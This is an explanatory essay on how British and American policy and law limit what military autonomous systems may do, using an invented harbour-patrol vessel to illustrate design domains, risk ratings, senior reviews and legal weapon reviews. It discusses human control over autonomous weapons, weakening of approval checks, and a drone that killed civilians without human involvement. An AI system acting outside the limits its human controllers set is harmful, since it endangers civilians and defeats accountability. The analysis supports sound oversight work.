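# Limiting what military autonomous systems may do, in peacetime and in conflict

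## What limited authority means for an autonomous system

Armed forces now use many machines that do part of a job without a person at the controls, such as aircraft that fly search patterns, boats that patrol, and munitions that look for their own targets. Whoever deploys one must decide which actions it may take on its own, which need a person's approval first, and which it may never take. These limits matter for unarmed machines too, because an unarmed boat can still hit a swimmer or wrongly report a fishing crew as intruders to armed personnel.

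The United Kingdom has allocated over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The same article describes a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement.

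In law, only people have authority, because only they can give an order and answer for it afterwards. Software has permissions, each of which is a class of action it may carry out without fresh human input. A system's operational authority is the set of permissions that people have granted it for a stated mission, place and period. An autonomous boat, for example, can have wide operational authority in one harbour on Monday and almost none in another on Tuesday.

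### Automated and autonomous systems

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a 2024 directive from the UK Ministry of Defence, draws a workable distinction between automated and autonomous machines. An automated system can run with little human involvement, but it will "only perform pre-programmed actions". An autonomous system starts from a goal set by a human operator, senses its surroundings, and chooses one of several courses of action. It is still autonomous if people supervise it. For example, a lock gate that closes when the water reaches a mark is automated, while a boat that is told to patrol a harbour and works out its own route around the ferries is autonomous.

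The ministry adds that the overall activity of an autonomous system may be predictable even though its individual actions are not. A simple automated machine's program serves as a list of everything the machine will do, but an autonomous machine has no such list, so somebody has to write down the limits on what it may do.

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that there is no consensus on what counts as autonomous, and describes a continuum from manual operation through automatic to fully autonomous behaviour. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a book chapter on AI in military systems, Schraagen illustrates the disagreement with Phalanx and Goalkeeper, shipboard defences from the 1970s that contain no AI but detect, track and engage incoming threats once a person has switched them on. Both are autonomous under the US Department of Defense definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can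 select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Kaber's stricter framework excludes them because it requires that a machine also govern itself, down to defining its own goals. In Kaber's view, no system yet meets this standard outside known and static environments.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen avoids this dispute by rejecting a clean division between autonomous machines and the rest. He borrows from Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is real but bounded, because people have limited memory and attention and so reason sensibly within a simplified model of their situation. Schraagen argues that machines are in a similar position. Their capacity to keep functioning, act without help and govern themselves is very limited compared with the variety of environments they meet, and they behave autonomously only with regard to a simplified model of the world.

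He then separates two layers, platform autonomy and mission autonomy. Platform autonomy is what the machine does by itself after activation. Mission autonomy covers what the machine should do and within which constraints. Despite its name, it belongs to the commander, the planners, and the designers and testers who came before them. These people order the task and set the conditions within which the platform works.

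Autonomy therefore belongs to a function in a context, so asking whether a whole boat is autonomous is not very useful. One boat may plan its own route, switch on its lights by timer, and need a person with a joystick to berth it. Its route planning may work well in a sheltered harbour and badly in open sea. Conn (2025) argues that knowing a system is autonomous is not enough to tell whether it is problematic, and that some autonomous functions, such as path planning for a robot, are generally uncontroversial. That supports setting limits function by function. But Conn also warns that an error in one component can cause a chain of errors in others. A seemingly harmless route planner that leaves the camera facing the sun can spoil the identification that follows.

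Eggert, a contributor to the same book as Schraagen, raises the serious objection that a person who programs a weapon does not thereby control which target it later picks. Schraagen replies that if the weapon later departs from its constraints, its testers have not done their job, and commanders would not accept it. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, similarly argues that constraints and targeting parameters set in advance can preserve clear lines of responsibility, even for weapons that choose targets with nobody watching.

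Schraagen's reply depends entirely on testing, but his own chapter gives reasons to worry about testing. He imagines a coalition commander who asks whether an allied country's AI-enabled system has been thoroughly tested. The experts say it has, but the test conditions may not match the conditions of use, and the commander has no time to find out. Limits set in advance therefore do amount to human control, but only to the extent that someone has good evidence of how the system behaves within them.

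### A harbour-patrol vessel

An invented example makes the distinctions easier to handle. Real counterparts exist: MarineLink's *Autonomous Vehicles Solve (and Create) Problems for Ports* describes Corsair, a 24-foot craft that its maker, Saronic, offers for port and harbour security among other uses. Suppose that a navy keeps a similar vessel at one of its harbours. It is 8 metres long, reaches 25 knots, and patrols a basin of 3 kilometres by 2 (these figures, and all later ones about the vessel, are illustrative). It carries radar, cameras, a searchlight, a loudhailer and a radio, and no weapons. It has five functions:

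- patrolling, which means planning a route, steering it and keeping clear of other traffic;
- detecting and tracking boats that approach;
- identifying them as, say, a ferry, a fishing boat or unknown;
- warning them by light, loudhailer or radio;
- reporting their position, a picture and the identification to a watch room ashore.

An operator sits in the watch room. The harbour commander, a naval officer, is responsible for the harbour's security and can send a crewed patrol boat to meet a suspicious arrival. A supplier built the vessel, a regulator sets the safety rules it must meet, and a senior officer has accepted the risk of running it. The skippers of approaching boats also count, although they never agreed to be involved. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to identify everyone an AI-enabled system affects, including civilians, and to assess the effect on each group.

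### What it can do, what it does acceptably, what it may do, and what the law allows

People often run four things together when they talk about what a machine like this "is able" to do.

Engineering determines what the machine *can* do. The vessel can chase a speedboat at 25 knots, or put itself across another boat's bow. Machines tend to be capable of much more than any one job requires. Baird Maritime's *25USV2401* describes two 27-foot prototypes that the shipbuilder HII and its partner MetalCraft Marine delivered to the US Marine Corps in December 2025. HII says it can configure the design for surveillance, for launching smaller drones, or for strike.

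*What the machine has a record of doing acceptably* is a matter of evidence. The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which the designers meant the system to work. The approved ODD is the part of it in which somebody has demonstrated acceptable performance. If the designers built the harbour vessel for day and night, in visibility down to 1 kilometre, but the trials took place only by day with at least 2 kilometres of visibility, the approved ODD is daylight with at least 2 kilometres of visibility. Hours at sea are not enough evidence on their own. HII cites more than 2,200 hours of government-led tests for the software in its craft, but that total does not show which functions ran, in what weather, or how often they went wrong.

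A system's operational authority is what people decide its software may do on a particular mission. The law separately limits what the commander may order, and engineering cannot change those limits.

Three of these should sit inside one another like boxes:

```
CAN DO: chase, block, patrol by day or night
   |
   +-- DEMONSTRATED: patrol, detect, identify, warn and
       report, by day, with 2 km visibility
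          |
          +-- PERMITTED TONIGHT OR TODAY: some or all of
              that, inside the harbour basin

LAWFUL: a separate boundary, drawn around PERMITTED
```

The legal boundary cuts across the two outer boxes. The vessel can do some things that no commander may lawfully order and cannot do others that the law would allow. Every permitted action must fall inside both the demonstrated set and the lawful set. In symbols, with C for can do, D for demonstrated, P for permitted and L for lawful, D ⊆ C and P ⊆ D ∩ L.

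Now suppose the commander, short of crews, extends the patrol into the night. The vessel is now permitted to operate in conditions where its performance has not been demonstrated. The engine and thermal camera still work, and the software labels an unlit skiff "fishing boat" as quickly as it would by day, but nobody knows how often that label is wrong after dark. The operator, who learned to trust the labels by day, lets the skiff pass. No alarm sounds, because the vessel is doing what its permissions allow, and the officer who accepted the risk has in effect accepted one that nobody measured.

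The UK Ministry of Defence says that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain (ODD) or guarantee error-free behaviour inside it. Its directive therefore demands constraints on behaviour, for instance on place or time, and explains that these allow people to quantify the risk better. For example, a team can estimate how often the vessel misidentifies boats in one basin by day, but not how often it does so when the only limit is "at sea".

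The demonstrated set can also shrink even if the system itself doesn't change. When the ministry buys a civilian system, its teams must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker had in mind and those of military use, and test for any loss of performance. Adversaries are the most difficult part of that difference because they can adapt. Smugglers, for example, can learn to disguise a speedboat by draping it in nets. Schraagen quotes Lindsay, another contributor to his book, on the more general point that AI depends on plentiful data and stable collective judgments, and war makes both scarce.

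Other mismatches cause different problems. If the vessel orders boats out of a public channel that the commander has no power to close, performing flawlessly does not justify the order. If its permissions are much narrower than the evidence would support, the vessel is less useful, and safety may suffer too, because a crewed boat then has to go out and meet the unknown arrival.

### Safety cases, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict

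An organisation argues for the demonstrated set with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British defence standard that the ministry cites defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system may still cause some harm, and somebody has to judge how much is tolerable. Because the argument covers only the stated use and environment, a safety case for the daytime patrol does not cover the same patrol at night.

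Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for political or tactical reasons, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. They matter even for an unarmed vessel, because its reports, including any mistaken identifications, can prompt armed people to act.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties conduct an armed conflict. Its best-known principles require them to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Other law applies on an ordinary peacetime night in harbour, and this affects how much risk is acceptable.

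### Who does what

The designer builds the system, states its ODD and discloses its known weaknesses. The regulator sets or interprets the safety requirements but does not run missions. In British military aviation, for example, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives guidance on AI in safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path. The risk owner is the named person who judges whether the evidence is adequate and accepts the risk that remains after precautions. The commander grants the operational authority for a mission, within the law and the rules of engagement. The operator watches the system and steps in when necessary.

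With so many people involved, blame can fall on the operator, who acted last, or on no one. The UK Ministry of Defence tries to prevent both. Under its directive, the operator is not solely responsible for the behaviour of an AI-enabled system, and every agreed context of use needs a statement of where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, people must check these arrangements again. Teams that divide functions between human and machine must also show that the division leaves no gap in accountability. Merchant shipping can draw on a simpler tradition. Under the new international code for autonomous ships, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026).

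The supplier is the harder case. According to Whittaker's summary of the ministry's 2026 handbook for AI practitioners, in *AI and Defence*, ministry organisations nominate senior officers who are accountable for the ethical use of AI, but the ministry does not expect its suppliers to appoint one. The people who know most about how the vessel's identification software fails may work outside that chain of accountability, so the contract has to require them to share what they know. Schraagen mentions Cummings's argument that industry and the services that buy the weapons, rather than the individual commander, should bear the burden of proving performance and safety. That seems right for the harbour as well. A commander with fog coming in cannot audit an image classifier, but she can check whether visibility is still above 2 kilometres if somebody has told her that this is the limit.

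## Finding out which rules apply and who must approve

A visibility limit for a patrol boat is binding only if someone has the authority to set it. A team with a new system must therefore first classify it, find the policy that governs it, and identify who must approve it. An American team starts by asking whether the system is a weapon, while a British team starts by asking whether it contains AI. An unarmed boat that contains AI can therefore fall outside the main American policy on autonomy but within the British one.

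### How the United States classifies a system

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of lethal and non-lethal weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It would therefore not apply to an American version of the harbour vessel, though other American rules on safety and AI would.

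A weapon is classed as autonomous if it selects its own targets, and as semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the munition.

Whether a weapon is being used semi-autonomously or autonomously depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts, but a general class of target, such as one model of tank, does not. An operator who sends a weapon against four particular boats is therefore using it semi-autonomously, while one who sends it against any boat of a certain type in a bay is using an autonomous weapon, even though both have in some sense chosen what to attack.

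"Fire and forget" missiles are a borderline case. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. A team therefore cannot classify these missiles from the hardware alone.

### What the directive requires of a weapon

The central rule requires designers to make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". The rule does not require a person to approve each shot, and a commander may exercise judgment earlier by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against which targets.

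There is a reasonable argument for this looseness. A gun that defends a ship against a missile has seconds to act, and a person who had to approve each burst would often be too late. A weapon that searches a coastline for an hour leaves much more time for a person to look at the target. A single fixed rule would suit one of these weapons badly. But two officials can read "appropriate" very differently, and the text gives outsiders little basis for holding either of them accountable.

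The limits on time and place are firmer. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, suppose a commander gives a weapon 20 minutes to find a particular enemy motorboat within an area of 4 square kilometres (illustrative figures). If the boat leaves that area, the weapon must stop or get operator input before following it. Getting that input requires a working radio link, so a weapon that may lose its link needs to be able to stop without one.

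### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American military officer, must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

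The first review covers design and plans. Officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a realistic test plan, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the team must have results showing that trained people can use the weapon with appropriate judgment, that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment and data, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that the full legal review is complete.

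The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the department bought it. A team therefore cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype and then sending it on operations. Real tests and experiments do not count as fielding.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials approved. What counts as "substantial" is left to judgment. This will be a recurring problem for software that engineers update every few weeks, because small updates can add up to a substantial change over a year.

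Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend occupied bases, or platforms with people aboard, by engaging equipment such as incoming missiles during sudden or massed attacks;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that engage equipment in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
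- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the target is equipment and an operator can stop the weapon. Defence of this kind is often urgent and probably puts fewer bystanders at risk, though debris and missed shots can still kill people. A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, legal review and a design that permits human judgment. Officials should document why they consider it exempt. Commanders need senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

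In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the three officials' approvals and the guidelines for reviewing them. The policy on human judgment and the duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading both still apply when the senior review is waived.

It is hard to tell from outside how strictly officials apply the process. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed to a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 edition. When the group asked about this in January 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual weapons. The public evidence does not show whether the review deterred risky proposals, the exemptions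 covered everything the services wanted, or reviews took place in secret.

### Is the directive still in force?

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (official papers' current name for the defense secretary) 90 days to complete it, a deadline that fell by the end of September, and ordered a review every year after that.

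The order gives few details about what the update should contain. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and using systems that are reliable, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon that fires by itself under supervision would meet that definition. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment.

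Later announcements about drones do not settle which edition of the directive is in force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about setting up a new headquarters for drones and robotics. The article does not mention the directive, but a memo about staffing and deadlines would not necessarily mention it. Anyone approving a weapon should therefore check the current edition on the Pentagon's official directives website rather than rely on the 2023 text or a news story about it.

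The law and the Pentagon's own policy matter more than they did a year ago because limits set by suppliers have weakened. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February by directing officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and then signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI that permits "any lawful use". The White House has since told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's approval. If contracts follow this approach, a supplier's terms of use will no longer restrict what its software does in a weapon.

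### Did the January memo drop the judgment requirement?

Human Rights Watch also claimed that the AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The memo's public text does not support that claim. It does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment over the use of force, and it does not cancel any weapons policy by name.

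Two later facts also count against the claim. In June the president ordered an update to the policy, which he would have had no reason to do if Hegseth had already cancelled it. A Bloomberg report published that month, which NDTV carried, still described the judgment requirement as current policy. However, the memo has a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

But the group had some reason to worry. Although the memo leaves Directive 3000.09 in force, it strongly encourages officials to get around rules of that kind and gives them new ways to do so. Hegseth tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to treat trade-offs about risk as if the country were at war. He orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that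 can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is department policy, and the memo does not exempt it from the board's power, but it is unclear whether the board could set aside a directive that has its own waiver procedure.

The memo also calls for the newest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Under the directive, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms calls for two new senior reviews. To follow both when updating the AI model in a weapon, a department would need either very fast reviews or a broad definition of a small change.

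### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, a new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

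The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says decisions made with AI raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. Whatever automated tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for obeying the law of war.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the reply describes the present and the doctrine a possible future. The reply also covers only "AI technologies," so it can be true even though the Navy has used autonomous weapons for decades. The shipboard gun Phalanx, for example, counts as autonomous under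 the directive but contains no AI.

The doctrine changes little for someone seeking an approval. It guides how forces plan attacks and cannot replace the senior review of a weapon. It does show what kind of weapon planners expect to request, and therefore what the next edition of Directive 3000.09 will have to address.

### Faster approvals and new offices

Hegseth has meanwhile shortened other approvals, especially for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order he signed on 28 September. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers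 will issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

Delay is risky, because an attack drone can kill people at a base while officials are still deciding whether to approve its defences. But the incentives now favour approval, because an official must explain a refusal in writing and, on this account, need not explain a hasty approval. The ban on repeat reviews also works only if the second use is the same as the first. A jammer that one service cleared for a desert base may disrupt ambulances or aircraft near a city.

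The department said that the order does not change existing rules on the use of counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that the secretary had reissued the order, so a team that relies on it still needs the corrected text.

The people in charge are also changing. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent, and its planners want it to have some of the powers of a military service. The planners noted that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. These changes do not remove the three reviewers named in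 the 2023 directive. A team may find that a different office now buys and promotes its system, but that office's support does not count as approval.

### How the United Kingdom sorts by risk

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers unarmed systems too. It applies to defence projects that use AI, from target recognition to personnel software, but exempts minor tools such as predictive text on a phone. The ministry publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system performs a task rather than the task itself.

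The team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start, and again whenever a material change alters the risk. "Ethical" is broad here and includes physical injury. The assessors consider how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, and give the use an overall rating. The rating determines who must approve:

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
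| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The top-level budget organisation, such as the navy's own command, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore be referred to ministers if it is dangerous enough. Each top-level organisation also appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and the leaders of medium-risk and high-risk projects must inform that officer. If a project moves from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

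The ministry bases the rating on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with controls "in place and working as intended". This makes sense for comparing finished designs, but it has a weakness. Suppose that the harbour vessel would cause a serious collision once in 5 years without a slow zone around the ferry pier, and once in 100 years with it. The rating uses the second figure. Now suppose that the slow zone relies on satellite navigation, which is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. The expected rate becomes

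0.95 × 1/100 + 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.0195 a year,

or about one collision in 51 years, nearly double the rate on which the approval rested. (All these figures are illustrative.) The more a project leans on a control that nobody has proved, the lower it can rate itself and the fewer senior people will look at it. An approver should therefore ask what the rating would be if the most important control failed.

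Projects that use AI for kinetic effects (broadly, physical force) or in novel or contentious ways get special attention whatever their budget. They must go to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. This wording could mean that every weapon goes to the unit or that only the riskier ones do, so a team with an armed system would be wise to refer it.

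The directive is also less strict in practice than its many uses of "must" suggest. In a cover note, the ministry calls it in many respects an "aiming point", because the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years. The text examined here dates from November 2024, which made a review due by November 2026, so a team should confirm which version applies before using the table.

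### Must a person choose each target?

The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners want and that Bloomberg describes as much stronger than the American wording. But the ministry says that people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement" across the life of the system. That could mean that an operator picks each target, or that a commander sets the area, the time and the type of target and then lets the weapon search.

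The text does not clearly rule out the second reading, so Britain could relax the requirement that a person choose each target without rewriting the principle. The practical reasons for doing so are that people may be too slow to respond to a massed drone attack, and that an enemy who jams the link can disable a weapon that needs human approval to fire. But a person who looks at a particular target may notice something no planner foresaw, such as a child on the deck or a crew with their hands up.

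How much useful human judgment is given up depends on the target. The loss is small when software may choose any incoming drone over open water, and large when it may choose any small boat in a busy harbour. A policy that permits both under one phrase needs a further rule to separate them, and the American exemptions for supervised defence against equipment are a clearer attempt at one.

In a 2019 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" made up of many steps, including legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and orders for a particular operation. An advantage of this system is that control doesn't depend on a single approval, but it is also harder to identify who should have refused.

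### Legal review of new weapons

A weapon approved under a ministry's policy can still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense's own policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when the department modifies them.

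The reviewers first ask whether any rule bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons. They then ask whether people can use it in a way that respects the general rules, above all the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. The second question is easy for an ordinary rifle, because the soldier distinguishes the targets. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewers have to know how well the software does this, in which places and against which targets. They will often find that the weapon is lawful only under certain conditions. For example, it may be lawful against warships in the open sea but unlawful in a fishing port. The commander who receives the weapon must then be told those conditions.

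Article 36 has large gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons, no international body checks the results, and states need not publish them. The scope of "means or method of warfare" is also unsettled. An unarmed boat that only takes pictures probably needs no review, but if its software sends targets directly to a gun ashore, the boat and gun together are much closer to a weapon. The British rule that teams must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project, and at any relevant later stage, helps catch such cases.

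### New law or existing law?

For years, states have met in Geneva to discuss whether this is enough. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Human Rights Watch wants them to adopt a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. It argues that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they miss subtle signs of people's intentions, that biased algorithms could harm some groups more than others, and that opaque software would make it hard to hold an operator or developer responsible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has also called for a ban.

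Defenders of existing law reply that it already forbids what critics fear. An attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants is unlawful whether a person or a machine picks the target, and the commander who ordered it can be held responsible. The Russian drone attack of July 2026 raises questions about how existing rules are enforced at least as much as about whether new ones are needed. A ban would also have to define autonomous weapons, and experts disagree about whether a gun from the 1970s is autonomous.

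The argument that these systems recognize targets poorly is the weaker part of the case for a treaty, because it depends on the technology and the setting. A sensor that fails in a market may work well against submarines. The argument about responsibility is harder to answer. Existing law forbids a commander to attack recklessly, but it does not specify how much she must know about a classifier before she relies on it, and Article 36 lets every state set its own standard. A treaty could set a common minimum for that knowledge without banning anything, though it would do little about states that refuse to join.

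States were due to decide what to do with their expert group's work at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Readers can check the conference's final document for any new mandate to negotiate. No decision there could bind a navy immediately. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement, and a new protocol binds only the states that later accept it. A team approving a weapon therefore has to apply the law that already binds its country.

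### Routing the harbour vessel

Suppose the harbour vessel is British. Its AI plans routes and recognises boats, so JSP 936 applies even though the vessel carries no weapon. The team first takes legal advice on collision rules, the commander's powers over the public channel, and what the team may do with pictures of people aboard other boats. It then lists everyone the vessel could affect, including swimmers and fishing crews, and assesses the harms for each of the vessel's modes.

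The main harms are that the vessel could strike somebody or report a harmless crew as intruders. The team rates the remaining risk as moderate, given a speed limit in crowded water and a watch officer who checks the picture before sending the armed patrol boat. At that rating, the navy's own command makes the decision, and the project leader informs its senior officer for responsible AI. This approval is in addition to the safety case and the risk owner's acceptance of the remaining risk. The vessel and these ratings are invented.

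If the commander later wants night patrols, the team must reassess, because this is a material change that alters the risk. If the watch officer cannot make out faces or nets in a thermal image, one of the controls that supported the moderate rating no longer works. The rating might then rise to major, which would move the decision up to a defence-level committee.

Arming the vessel changes the route in both countries, and by how much depends on what the software may do with the gun:

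| Version of the vessel | Under JSP 936 | Under Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon | Rating decides the level of approval | Not covered |
| Gun; an operator selects each target | Special attention as a kinetic effect; new rating | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Gun; software selects uncrewed attack boats while an operator can stop it | As above, probably with a higher rating | Autonomous, but probably exempt as supervised defence |
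| Gun; software selects any boat it labels hostile, with no supervision | Hard to square with meaningful human control | Autonomous; senior review before development and before fielding |

Every armed version needs a legal review and rules of engagement, and the approval for the unarmed version doesn't cover the armed ones. The British team would refer each armed version to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit. A classifier error that would previously have sent a patrol boat to the wrong skiff could now lead someone to fire on it, or cause the gun to fire on its own.

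The third version may not qualify for the American exemption, which covers equipment as a target. An uncrewed boat packed with explosives is clearly covered. A speedboat with two people aboard is also equipment, but firing on it would probably kill them, and the directive does not specify whether the exemption covers that case. A team in doubt can have its service ask the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons, which advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval. If the software cannot reliably distinguish crewed boats from uncrewed ones, the team should not claim the exemption, because it cannot show that the gun will fire only at targets the exemption allows.

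## Writing down what the system may do

Once a team knows which rules apply to its system and who must approve it, it still has to write the limits down in a document. Engineers build from this document, the risk owner signs it, and the operator consults it when something unusual appears on the radar. An instruction such as "Patrol the harbour safely" is too vague for any of them.

The work goes best in a set order, because each step supplies what the next one needs:

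1. Describe the operating context: where the system will work, and among which people and machines.
2. Define the operational design domain (ODD).
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Set bounds on place, time and function.
5. Assign a permission level to each function.
6. Record who may change each entry.

Teams usually repeat these steps, since a hazard they find at step 3 may show that the domain from step 2 is too wide. JSP 936, a UK Ministry of Defence directive, contains most of these duties but spreads them across the document and does not require any one development lifecycle.

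### The operating context and the military delta

The ministry requires teams to define the operating context clearly and explain it to risk owners and operators. For the harbour vessel, that context includes the weather, the tides, the ferry timetable, the fishing fleet, the summer swimmers, the number of people in the watch room, and anyone who might want the vessel to fail.

Adversaries account for much of the "military delta" between civilian and military use. The UK Ministry of Defence singles out the safety and security needs that arise because an adversary may act against the system. Teams should analyse how others around the system could predictably behave, in friendly and hostile surroundings, and what happens if they push it outside its operational design domain (ODD).

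Suppose the supplier first sold the harbour vessel to a commercial port for surveying the seabed. Its software gives way to any boat on a collision course, which works well when other skippers also want to avoid a collision. In a naval harbour, an intruder in a fast dinghy can drive at the vessel repeatedly and force it out of the area he wants to enter. The software is working as designed, and trials among ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem. The team needs trials in which a crewed boat plays the intruder.

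Identity is another example. Many boats broadcast their name and position by radio, and a civilian port can usually believe them. But a smuggler can broadcast the name of a local trawler. A team that takes the differences between military and civilian use seriously would therefore forbid the software to label a boat "expected" based on its broadcast alone.

The delta also affects what the vessel should do when its sensor readings are unclear or contradictory. The ministry tells teams to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means carrying on in some form. A boat that stops whenever its cameras and radar disagree may be safe in an empty basin, but an intruder could easily stop its patrol by causing such a disagreement.

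### Defining the domain

The operational design domain (ODD) should be a list of conditions with numbers, and each number needs an instrument or a person to measure it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires someone to monitor the environment often enough to ensure that the AI stays inside its ODD. For example, the ODD should specify "visibility of at least 2 kilometres" rather than "good visibility", and there should be a visibility meter on the pier or a watch officer who checks for a landmark at a known distance.

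The ministry also requires tests across the whole domain, including its edges and realistic unusual cases, and a demonstration that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. To justify a 2-kilometre limit, some trials would therefore have to take place in haze, close to the limit, and some beyond it. Trials on ten clear days would not be enough.

These duties concern the AI. The engine, hull and crew also have limits, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) covers for all military equipment. It says teams should propose an "operating envelope" during concept and design, as part of the safety case, and evaluate the risks of any wider use they are considering in advance. "Should" here means good practice, but people must assess the risks from any shortfall in maintenance, operator training or crewing, and put controls in place where necessary, such as limiting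 operations. If the only fully trained operator is ill, the harbour vessel may have a smaller envelope that day, whatever the weather.

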